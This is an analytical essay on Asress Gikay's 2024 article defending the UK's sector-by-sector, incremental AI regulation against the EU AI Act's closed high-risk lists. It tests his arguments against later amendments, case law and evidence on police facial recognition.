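# Asress Adimi Gikay's comparison of the UK's incremental AI regulation with the EU AI Act

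## The article and the two systems it compares

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a single law, the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which covers nearly every industry and sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. In March 2023, the UK government instead asked regulators, such as the data protection and financial authorities, to apply five general principles to AI under their existing powers.

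Asress Adimi Gikay is Senior Lecturer in AI, Disruptive Innovation and Law at Brunel University London. He teaches AI law and data protection, and his Brunel staff page, *Dr Asress Gikay*, lists many of his press articles on facial recognition. His 25-page article, *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, appeared in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* on 29 June 2024. Gikay (2024) argues that the UK should not copy the EU AI Act. He wants the UK to keep its sector-by-sector approach, but give it statutory force and add a general test for high risk.

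He states five arguments:

1. The EU AI Act decides what is high-risk by closed lists, a method he calls "compartmentalised risk classification", and such lists cannot regulate AI in proportion to its dangers.
2. The EU chose this method largely to stay consistent with its New Legislative Framework, the common model for its product safety laws, and the UK could slide into the same habit because it kept several of those laws after Brexit.
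3. The theory behind the UK approach is incrementalism, which means changing existing rules in small steps as evidence of harm appears. It is compatible with sorting AI by risk, provided the UK avoids closed lists.
4. Incremental regulation would not make UK technology firms less competitive, and lower compliance costs would encourage useful innovation.
5. The proposal is compatible with human rights and with human rights impact assessments.

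Across these five, Gikay makes two separate claims, that closed lists are a bad way to define high risk and that a single AI law for all sectors is premature, whatever its method of classification. Neither claim depends on the other, since a law for all sectors could use a general test and a sector regulator could draw up a closed list. Gikay recognises the second possibility and warns UK regulators against it, but much of his evidence against the EU AI Act concerns its lists and does not bear on whether a cross-sector law is premature.

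Gikay distrusts both the people who oversell AI and the people who, in his view, dramatise its dangers to bring regulation down on their competitors. In his opening pages he gives the example of a 2023 statement, signed by several chief executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He objects that the signatories never explained the threat, and he cites Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who suspected that they wanted to burden their rivals. A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false, so this is a weak reason to pass over extinction risk. Gikay does so anyway, and the rest of the article is about discrimination, wrongful arrest, unsafe delivery robots and similar harms.

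### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to banks, schools, hospitals and police forces. Its main exemptions, listed in *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover purely military, defence or national security uses, systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, and individuals who use AI in their private lives.

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the definitions, contains no formula for combining the two, so the definition alone does not determine whether a rare catastrophe is a greater risk than a frequent nuisance. The harm must also threaten one of the interests that the Act protects, which Gikay lists as health and safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

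The strictest tier bans certain practices outright. The European Commission counts nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and real-time facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions). The ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, comes from an amending law of July 2026 and takes effect in December 2026.

High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in surgical robots. The provider, the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name, must manage risks, use data of suitable quality, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the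 legal requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must supervise and monitor it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act after delays in writing the technical standards that firms need in order to comply. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses in sensitive areas such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Both the compliance costs that Gikay calls excessive and the benefits that the EU expects are therefore still forecasts.

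The lightest tier imposes only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, must be labelled.

Gikay counts three risk tiers in the EU AI Act, where many scholars count four (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk). He argues that systems on which the Act imposes no requirements cannot form one of its categories. Scholars who find a separate "limited-risk" tier base it on Article 95, which invites providers to follow the high-risk standards voluntarily, but he does not think this invitation creates a new class. He adds that the terms "limited", "low" and "minimal" risk appear in none of the Act's provisions, and he does not think anyone could draw a legal line between them.

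The European Commission and the Council of the EU both divide AI systems into four levels of risk, which differs from Gikay's count. In the Council's pyramid, spam filters and video games are in the unregulated level. The Commission's fourth level is also whatever the Act leaves unregulated, so both counts describe the same rules and the difference matters little to Gikay's argument.

Gikay is slightly wrong when he writes that systems outside the three tiers carry no obligations. Article 4 of the AI Act required all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council softened this to a duty to take measures that support "AI literacy".

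General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many tasks and be built into other firms' products. They have their own rules. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of the most capable or widely used ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or society. The Commission says these duties apply from August 2025. Gikay does not treat general-purpose models as a further risk tier, because a system built on one can be prohibited, high-risk or low-risk depending on its use.

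### The UK white paper

The UK government set out its plan in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a policy document that precedes any legislation) published on 29 March 2023. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, quote its ambition to make the country an "AI superpower". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023), quotes the sentence that best explains the government's caution: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation."

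The white paper proposed no new AI regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators would interpret the laws they already enforce in the light of five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy)

At first, regulators would have no legal duty to apply the principles. Data Protection Report (2023), a law blog, expected regulators to issue practical guidance within six to twelve months. The government anticipated that it would later need a statutory duty requiring regulators to have regard to the principles, once it had observed the voluntary version and if Parliament had time. Meanwhile, according to the UK government's *AI regulation* (2023), a central function inside government would coordinate, oversee and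 evaluate the whole framework.

The effect of a principle under this plan depends on the existing law that supports it. Gikay gave an example in a June 2023 blog post, *The UK's pro-innovation AI regulatory framework is a step in the right direction*. Fairness means, among other things, that an AI system should not discriminate. Public authorities have a duty under the Equality Act to consider how their decisions affect different groups, so a regulator can tie the principle to an enforceable duty. Private companies have no such duty, so they can choose whether to follow that part of the principle.

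### Why the EU law reaches UK firms anyway

Many UK firms will have to follow the EU AI Act whatever the UK Parliament does. Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their system "is used in the Union" (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). A Manchester company that sells CV-sorting software to a German employer falls under the first rule. A London recruiter that runs such software in the UK and sends the rankings to a client in Paris falls under the second, even though it has sold no software to anyone in the EU.

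The scope of the second rule is unclear. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, points out that a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's binding provisions) refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. Article 2 does not mention intention. A UK firm whose customer forwards a report to Brussels without the firm's knowledge is therefore not covered under the recital's wording, but may be under Article 2's. Gikay writes of UK firms "targeting the EU market", which is closer to the recital, though he also cites the broader rule correctly.

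Whatever rules the UK adopts, firms that export to the EU must still meet the EU's. If the two sets differ, exporters would have to follow both, while firms that sell only in the UK would follow only the UK's. Gikay accepts this extra burden on exporters in return for lighter and more flexible rules at home.

### From the 2023 posts to the 2024 article

Gikay had backed the UK plan within about ten weeks of its publication. In a blog post of 2 June 2023, he gave three reasons: the plan let regulators act on evidence from real use instead of guesswork, it kept oversight with bodies that know their sectors, and its non-statutory form allowed a quick response to new risks. On 8 June he made much the same case for general readers in *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*, a shorter piece for the news site The Conversation.

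Both pieces already expressed reservations. The blog post called for a statute requiring regulators to implement and enforce the principles, because companies such as Google or Clearview AI would have no incentive to follow unenforceable guidelines. It also predicted that the government would most likely not impose this duty for at least two or three years. That forecast was fair, since *EU and UK approaches to AI* (Niestadt, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, found in March 2025 that the UK still had no general AI law and that its new government planned to regulate only the most powerful models.

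By 2024 Gikay's reservation had become one of his main complaints. He writes that the UK framework "takes flexibility to the extreme" because regulators begin without a statutory duty. *New study*, Brunel University London's press release for the article, repeats the phrase. Gikay had asked for a binding duty all along, but he no longer counts the lack of a statute among the plan's strengths.

Gikay's view of the EU changed more. In the Conversation piece he wrote that the UK framework "must be aligned with regulation elsewhere, especially the EU", and he wanted to strengthen the country's position as a leader in the field. In the article, a year later, he doubts that the UK has any reason to lead in AI regulation and urges it to avoid the central method of the EU law. His criticism of closed lists is also new, since in the 2023 pieces he described the high-risk category without objecting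 to how the EU decides what belongs in it.

### What the article leaves out

Gikay analyses only high-risk systems. He leaves out prohibited practices, although he notes that the Act lists those exhaustively too. He also leaves out general-purpose models, which he says raise enough issues for a separate study. This second omission has come to matter more over time because, according to Niestadt, the most powerful models are the one area where the UK government came to favour binding rules. Gikay does not say whether incremental regulation would suit these models.

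The European Parliament approved the EU AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May, but the official text appeared only on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. Gikay's article came out thirteen days before that, and he worked from an adopted version that still awaited linguistic corrections. The provisions he cites for the matters covered here have the same numbers in the published Act. Articles 3(2), 3(63) and 3(66) define risk, general-purpose model and general-purpose system, and Articles 2(1)(a) and 2(1)(c) contain the rules on territorial reach.

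Gikay correctly quotes the AI Act's definition of "safety component" from Article 3(14), but the definition has since changed. The term helps determine whether AI inside a product such as a lift or a toy is high-risk. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, which excludes those that only add convenience or improve performance. They explained that the old wording risked applying the high-risk label more widely than the risks justified, which is very close to one of Gikay's own complaints.

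## How the EU AI Act decides what is high-risk, and where Gikay says it fails

An AI system can be classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as scoring exams, or Annex I, a list of product safety laws. Gikay objects to both lists because they are closed. A system on neither list is exempt from the high-risk duties however dangerous it is, while a harmless system on one of them may still have to meet them.

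### The two lists

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains a few specific uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that only those uses count. For example, an AI system that prices life or health insurance is high-risk, but one that prices car or home insurance is not. Gikay gives behavioural advertising as a listed use, but it is not on the list, apart from targeted job advertisements. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so the system stays on the list.

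Annex I lists laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. To be high-risk under this annex, an AI system must be a product that one of these laws regulates, or a safety component of one, and the law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product. The European Commission gives the example of AI that times the closing of lift doors, which is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

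### What the label costs

Providers must manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life, and the system must meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. Gikay puts the cost of compliance at €193,000 to €330,000, including conformity assessment and a quality management system. In a footnote, he gives a figure of up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm that deploys a high-risk system.

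The first estimate comes from a 2022 paper by CECIMO, which represents European makers of machine tools. The second, from July 2021, comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that campaigns against heavy regulation of AI. Neither source is neutral, and both estimates were based on a draft of the Act. The figures for small firms are probably too high now, because the 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that was previously open only to the smallest.

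### Dangerous uses that the lists miss

Gikay's first example is software that forecasts migration flows. Authorities can use the forecasts to plan and allocate resources, but also to intercept boats at sea. The software may need only data on conflicts, displacement and natural disasters, in which case data protection law does not protect migrants. Annex III covers tools that assess the risk posed by an individual traveller, but not tools that make predictions about a whole region.

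Lawmakers left this gap deliberately. Gikay recounts that the European Parliament's draft amendments of May 2023 added migration forecasting to the list, but the final text left it out. He blames gaps of this kind on "a lack of foresight or mis-appreciation of the risk", but only the second explanation can be right here, because lawmakers already had the proposed wording in front of them. The general test he proposes, which would define high risk by principle instead of by list, might have covered these tools, but it would have done so by passing the decision from lawmakers to whoever applied the test.

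His second example is the software that banks use to detect money laundering, which could single out customers by race, religion or origin. Gikay concludes that Annex III's entry on profiling by police, or on their behalf, during criminal investigations does not cover this software, because a bank that monitors transactions is meeting its own legal duty to report suspicious ones. The European Commission's draft guidelines also say this software is not high-risk unless it is also used to assess creditworthiness.

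The lawmakers seem to have chosen this deliberately too. Recital 59 of the Act does not treat financial intelligence units' administrative analysis under money-laundering law as law enforcement. These units are the public bodies that receive banks' reports, and it would be odd to regulate the bank that sends a report more strictly than the unit that reads it. Annex III also makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. The European Commission does not think this exception covers money laundering, which it considers a separate matter already regulated by other EU laws.

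The fraud exception may be a better example for Gikay than the one he uses. Under the draft guidelines, a tool whose main purpose is to detect fraud stays outside the credit-scoring entry even if a lender may use its output to assess creditworthiness. An applicant wrongly flagged as a fraudster can be refused a mortgage, as can one with a low credit score, but only the credit-scoring system has to meet the high-risk requirements.

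The third example, a tool that audits a company's expenses to help it comply with financial rules, is the best candidate for an unforeseen gap, because nothing in the drafting history Gikay recounts concerns it. But its status is less clear than he suggests, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, which may include a tool that looks for staff who cheat on their expense claims. To show the stakes, he cites the prosecution of more than 700 UK Post Office branch managers because of faulty software. That software, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system, so an AI law would not have covered it, however broadly the law defined high risk.

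Gikay takes the money-laundering and expense examples from a 2023 study by the German organisation appliedAI, which examined more than 100 AI systems used in companies. For 40% of the systems, it was unclear whether they were high-risk. The study predates the final text of the Act, so the share may now differ.

Gikay cites the 40% figure as evidence that a closed list leaves out dangerous uses, but the figure measures uncertainty, which a general test would probably increase. A firm that cannot tell whether its software "evaluates creditworthiness" is unlikely to find it easier to tell whether the software poses a high risk. The figure therefore counts against his own proposal at least as much as against the EU's lists.

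Gikay also argues that gaps in the lists would hurt victims in court. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let people harmed by a high-risk system obtain evidence from its provider or deployer, and would have helped them prove that the system caused the harm. People harmed by other systems would have had no right to this evidence, and would have had help with causation only if a court found proof excessively difficult. The argument no longer applies because the Commission dropped the proposal. It announced the withdrawal in February 2025, foreseeing no agreement, and completed it later that year.

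### The delivery robot

Gikay illustrates the opposite error with a robot that delivers parcels. In a warehouse, it can follow set routes with few surprises, while on a city street it encounters cars and pedestrians. He argues that the risks in the two settings are very different, but that the Act ignores the setting and classifies the robot by its seats, wheels and speed.

| Robot | Product law that applies, according to Gikay | Section of Annex I in 2024 | Section since July 2026 |
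|---|---|---|---|
| At least one seat, two or three wheels | Regulation 168/2013 (light vehicles) | B | B |
| A seat, four wheels, faster than 25 km/h | Regulation 2018/858 (motor vehicles) | B | B |
| Anything else, for example no seat | Machinery Regulation | A | B |

The sorting does look absurd, since adding a seat to a parcel robot does not make it more dangerous. But Gikay overlooks the difference between the two sections of Annex I. The high-risk duties apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A. Article 2(2) of the Act exempts products under the laws in Section B from nearly all of those duties. A robot that counts as a vehicle is therefore labelled high-risk, but the Act itself does not require its maker to manage risks, check data or arrange human oversight. Those requirements would apply only through later changes to vehicle law. So in two of the three rows, the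 burden he describes did not follow from the Act even when he wrote. He also places the medical devices law in Section B, but it is in Section A.

Real delivery robots carry parcels and seldom have seats, so the machinery row matters most. In 2024 the duties applied to machinery only if the robot needed third-party assessment. Most machinery does not, because the manufacturer may assess it alone. Stricter procedures apply to the categories in the Machinery Regulation's own Annex I, and the European Commission links the high-risk label to that annex. The annex includes machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. A robot that used such a system to avoid pedestrians would have been high-risk, but one that relied on fixed rules to stop in time probably would not.

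For robots in the first group, Gikay's complaint was fair, since a maker that sold only to warehouses would have had the same duties as one that sold to city couriers. But he goes too far when he calls the context of use irrelevant to this route. In the European Commission's home heating examples, AI that adjusts how a gas appliance burns fuel counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that plans heating times around the household's habits does not if the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission is judging risk in context here, although it focuses more on the product's hazards than on where people use it.

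In July 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act now imposes no direct duties in any of the three rows. This relief may be temporary, because the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Why the EU used lists

Gikay thinks the AI Act uses closed lists because the EU built it around its product safety laws. Those laws had their own assessment procedures, and the drafters did not want to disturb them or make firms do the same work twice. They therefore classed AI as high-risk when it was part of a product that already needed an outside assessment. This left out systems with no link to a regulated product, such as credit scoring, so the drafters added Annex III, which he calls a "workaround". Because product laws mainly protect health and safety,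 other rights depend heavily on Annex III for protection, which makes gaps there more serious.

Gikay is clearly right about Annex I, since the European Commission writes that the Act "builds on the sectoral risk classification of regulated products". His explanation for Annex III is an inference, and the Commission gives a different reason for that list, which is to keep the rules targeted and avoid covering most systems in the eight areas. Drafters could have chosen a list for that reason even if they had no product laws to protect.

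### The tools for correcting the lists

Under Article 7, the Commission can change Annex III by delegated act, without a full legislative procedure. It can add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed, and remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. Gikay has three objections:

- The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas.
- The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, which he considers too slow for fast-moving technology.
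- The Commission may lack the political will to act.

The limit to eight areas is the most serious of these. The Commission could add migration forecasting, because migration is one of the areas, but it would struggle to fit something like companion chatbots into any of them. Article 7 also does not let the Commission amend Annex I. The six-month waiting period, which the 2026 amendments kept, matters less because the Parliament and the Council can end it early by declaring that they will not object. Even the full six months is short compared with the years before the high-risk duties apply.

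Article 6(3) works in the other direction and lets systems out of Annex III. A provider can exempt its own system if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Under the draft guidelines, software that cleans up a recording of an asylum or visa interview so that an official can hear it better may qualify, but software that rates the speaker's credibility does not. A provider cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts to avoid that classification, because authorities will assess the parts together.

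Gikay finds this exemption too narrow, but he also repeats Amnesty International's warning that it is a "dangerous loophole" because regulated firms assess themselves. These objections are hard to hold together, since a wider exemption would leave more to self-assessment. A general test would do the same unless a regulator examined every system first. Providers must still document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept these duties but shortened the registration form.

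A more telling criticism is that Article 6(3) can remove a harmless system from the high-risk list, but the Act has no matching rule to bring in a dangerous system from outside it. Article 6(3) also applies only to Annex III, so it could not have exempted the warehouse robot.

Gikay counts only these two correction tools, but Article 112 adds a third. It requires the Commission to consider every year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need changes. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether to extend the eight areas or add new ones. This partly answers his objection about the areas, although adding one would still require full legislation, which the Commission has no duty to propose.

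### Was the Act hard to change?

Gikay predicted that the Act, once adopted, would be difficult to change "even if new evidence emerges". He argued that any change would send an awkward political message and tamper with what the EU considers a major success.

Gikay was wrong about how quickly the Act could be amended. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Garrigues. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes them as the first formal amendments to the Act.

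The postponement gives providers sixteen more months, until December 2027, for the uses in Annex III and twelve more, until August 2028, for products under Annex I. It also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

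Several of the other amendments reduce the over-inclusion that Gikay criticised. The definition of a safety component is narrower, though it still covers AI whose failure would endanger someone. A product that needs outside assessment only because of something like radio interference no longer meets the condition for high risk. For machinery, the EU wrote that it was appropriate "to move to a sectoral approach", which is close to what he recommends for the UK. These changes support his criticism of the original Act, but they also show that the EU could fix at least part of the problem without abandoning its lists. The same law also banned "nudification" systems, which shows that the EU could respond to a new harm.

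Other developments support Gikay's criticism. The EU postponed the duties because preparations were late, before it had evidence of how the duties worked in practice. The product list in Annex I also proved hard to renegotiate, and disputes over it delayed the agreement that the European Parliament and Council were expected to reach in late April 2026. The two institutions left Annex III unchanged, so the Act still relies on closed lists, his main target, and tools for migration forecasting and detecting money laundering remain outside the high-risk class.

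Gikay also doubted that guidelines could fix the lists, and the European Commission has been slow to produce any. Leaseurope's *When is Artificial Intelligence High Risk?* (2025), a notice from the leasing industry's association, gives the legal deadline as 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance firm's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft predates the transfer of machinery to Section B, so the part on machinery needs rewriting.

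In the Commission's guidelines, the part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. It should settle some of the cases that appliedAI found unclear, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can use the guidelines to explain why a bank's anti-money-laundering tool is outside Annex III, but it would need a delegated act under Article 7 to add the tool.

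## Incremental regulation and the UK's version of it

UK ministers described their 2023 plan for regulating AI as "pro-innovation" and left sector regulators to carry it out. Gikay thinks "incrementalism" is a better name for the theory behind the plan, and tries to supply the theoretical defence he finds missing from earlier writing on the UK approach.

### The case for small steps

The idea comes from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who published "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" in 1959. Lindblom argued that officials facing a complex problem do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and correct it when they see the results. The effects of a small change are easier to predict, and a mistake is easier to reverse. He rejected the textbook method of defining the goals, listing every option, predicting the results of each and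 picking the best, because human intellect and the available information are too limited for anyone to do it.

Gikay cites three later applications of incrementalism. Lawrence Cunningham and David Zaring preferred gradual adjustment to sweeping reform of US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Robert Glicksman and Sidney Shapiro favoured deadline extensions and waivers in environmental law, based on evidence of actual harm. Antonio Franco and colleagues thought the EU could control the risks of nanomaterials by extending existing laws, if legislators made the necessary amendments.

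The environmental example fits the EU better than the UK. A regulator can extend a deadline or waive a duty only if a law has already imposed one, and the UK's five principles imposed no duties that anyone could later relax. The EU did extend a deadline when it postponed the high-risk duties, though not because of evidence about harm.

Gikay calls incrementalism "superior" for a new and complex technology whose harms nobody has yet measured. He does not discuss the objection that the political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised in a 1964 reply to Lindblom, that small steps work only if existing policy is broadly satisfactory and if the problems and the means of solving them stay much the same from one step to the next. Credit scoring, which lenders and their regulators have dealt with for decades, meets these conditions fairly well, but a general-purpose model that can write software, give medical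 advice and imitate a friend does not.

Gikay's version of incrementalism has four components: sector regulation, reliance on existing law, evidence of actual harm, and adaptability. He first set them out in a 2023 *Cambridge Law Journal* article on police facial recognition.

### Sector regulators

The main argument for separate regulators is expertise. Harm in consumer finance differs greatly from harm in health care, and the people who already supervise banks or hospitals know what to look for. Gikay adds that several regulators are safer than one. If firms gain control of the single national authority that regulates them, or if that authority adopts a misguided enforcement policy, the whole economy suffers. With several authorities, some may do better than others.

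Gikay concedes that one AI system may fall under several regulators, who may treat similar risks differently, ignore the side effects of pursuing their own narrow goals, or react to current public worries. He cites US privacy law as a warning. Congress passed separate statutes on drivers' records, video rentals, children's data and credit reports, among others, and several federal agencies enforce them alongside state laws. Gikay blames the result partly on weak enforcement and self-regulation, and partly on legislators adding rules sector by sector without considering the whole.

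Gikay contrasts this with the EU AI Act, which he wrongly says creates a single enforcement authority in each member state. Article 70 requires *at least* one market surveillance authority per country, and Article 74 generally has financial supervisors oversee banks' AI and existing product safety authorities oversee AI in regulated products. The EU therefore uses sector expertise too, but its authorities all enforce the same law.

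In their 2023 study of the white paper, Roberts and colleagues agreed with Gikay that sector regulators could produce rules suited to each context. But they doubted the government would let this happen, because it wanted to promote innovation by weakening checks and because Westminster and the devolved nations were at odds.

Later evidence mostly concerns regulators' funding and how clear the rules are. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, at least 13 UK regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. Holmes (2026), a peer who campaigns for an AI law, notes that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been frozen for over a decade. Even in finance, which should be a strong case for specialist regulators, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that firms get "little practical clarity"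 about how existing rules apply to AI, as quoted in *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW. Gikay's main remedy, a statutory duty, would not fund the staff needed to write clearer guidance.

### Existing law

Gikay illustrates the second component with credit scoring, the article's clearest example of what the five principles could add to the law. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions and entitles applicants to information about how a decision was made. The lender must provide the explanation, but the developer may not have kept a proper record of how the model works. A regulator could use the white paper's transparency principle to make developers build explainable software, keep technical documentation and open it to inspection. Parliament would not need to create a right to an explanation, because one already exists.

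The example also shows that existing law can get weaker. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction, so firms may now fully automate most important decisions if they inform people and let them contest the result and ask for human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

For public bodies, Gikay relies on the public sector equality duty. He argues that it works backwards through the supply chain: the police must consider whether facial recognition disadvantages any group, so the companies that sell it to them test for bias. (He also quotes a duty to reduce socio-economic inequality, in section 1 of the Equality Act, that was not in force in England when he wrote.)

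A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling, in a case brought by Ed Bridges of Cardiff, is awkward for this argument. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition since 2017. The court held that the force had breached the equality duty because it had never done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The duty provided a remedy only because someone sued, and by then the software had been in use for three years.

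Private companies are a harder case because the duty does not bind them, and people cannot sue a shop directly under the Human Rights Act for scanning customers' faces. Gikay leaves open whether such firms should have to assess the effects on equality. The gap remained in February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti raised it with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at a hearing transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan replied that equality law applies to private bodies, "particularly in an employment context", but that context does not cover shoppers.

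### Adaptability and the "UK AI Act"

Gikay thinks the UK differs from the muddled American approach because it has what he calls "coordinate sectoralism". Regulators keep their sectors, but they must all apply the same principles under a binding legal instrument, and a central body looks for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent enforcement. He writes that "the UK AI Act requires the Secretary of State" to create this body, the AI Authority.

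Gikay treats the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as law in the later pages of his article, although it has never been enacted and he correctly calls it a bill in the introduction. Lord Holmes introduced it in the House of Lords in November 2023 as a private member's bill, without government backing. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed later that month, before the Commons had debated it, because the parliamentary session ended early for the general election. Gikay's article appeared about five weeks later. Holmes reintroduced the bill in March 2025 and was still making the case for it in February 2026, but that session also ended without its becoming law.

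The mistake affects the argument because Gikay compares coordinate sectoralism, which in June 2024 was only one peer's proposal, with an EU law that the Parliament and Council had already adopted.

He did not think the bill was good enough in any case. He calls it "too sparse" and wants three additions:

- a statutory duty on regulators to enforce the common principles
- a clear process for making the rules in each sector
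- an AI Authority that can demand detailed reports from regulators, must be consulted on guidance, and can make non-binding recommendations

Because the recommendations would not be binding, a reluctant regulator could report that it had done little and continue as before. Pressure on regulators to act would have to come mainly from the statutory duty.

Gikay would keep the system adaptable by putting the detail in secondary legislation, which ministers make using powers given to them by an Act. He welcomes Parliament's "limited role" in scrutinising it because this saves time. But ministers could weaken the rules just as quickly, and Holmes's bill would even have let them abolish the AI Authority.

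### Evidence of harm: police facial recognition

With live facial recognition, police cameras scan the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist. If there is a match, officers decide whether to stop the person. Gikay uses this technology as his main evidence that a risk can seem much greater in theory than it is in practice.

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray reviewed six trial deployments of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police and could verify only eight of 42 matches (19.05%) as correct. Gikay accepts that this is alarming, but answers that in seven years of use, up to the end of 2023, UK police had not wrongly arrested anyone the technology misidentified. He credits human checks on the alerts and restraint by officers, and concludes that a ban based on inaccuracy alone would be a mistake.

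Gikay gives no source for the figure of zero wrongful arrests. Even if it is right, it leaves out most of what could go wrong. Of the 42 matches in Fussey and Murray's review, officers dismissed 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Human oversight did remove many errors, as Gikay says, but 14 of the 22 people stopped were the wrong person, and none of those 14 would appear in a count of wrongful arrests.

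The count also misses people who stay away from a street or a demonstration because of the cameras, and it would miss a wrongful arrest that nobody reported. Gikay doesn't say how many people the police stopped by mistake over the seven years, so we can't tell whether the count of zero reflects good safeguards or few stops. His comparison with the United States doesn't settle this, because the American wrongful arrests he mentions followed searches of stored images after a crime, a different use of the technology with different safeguards.

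Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, disagrees. She and Wenlong Li have argued that police trials of live facial recognition, including London's, may cause harm and wrongfully interfere with people's rights, and that they lacked adequate safeguards. Yeung was later special adviser to the inquiry behind the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which lists scanning faces in public without consent among the uses of AI that affect human rights. If scanning is itself a harm, it harms everyone who walks past the camera, regardless of how many arrests result. The courts are closer to Yeung than to Gikay here, since they treat the scan as an interference with privacy that the police must justify, though they have also accepted that the police can justify it.

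The best-known misidentification came just after Gikay's cut-off date. In 2024 the software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson in central London and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. They did not arrest him, so he too would be missing from Gikay's count.

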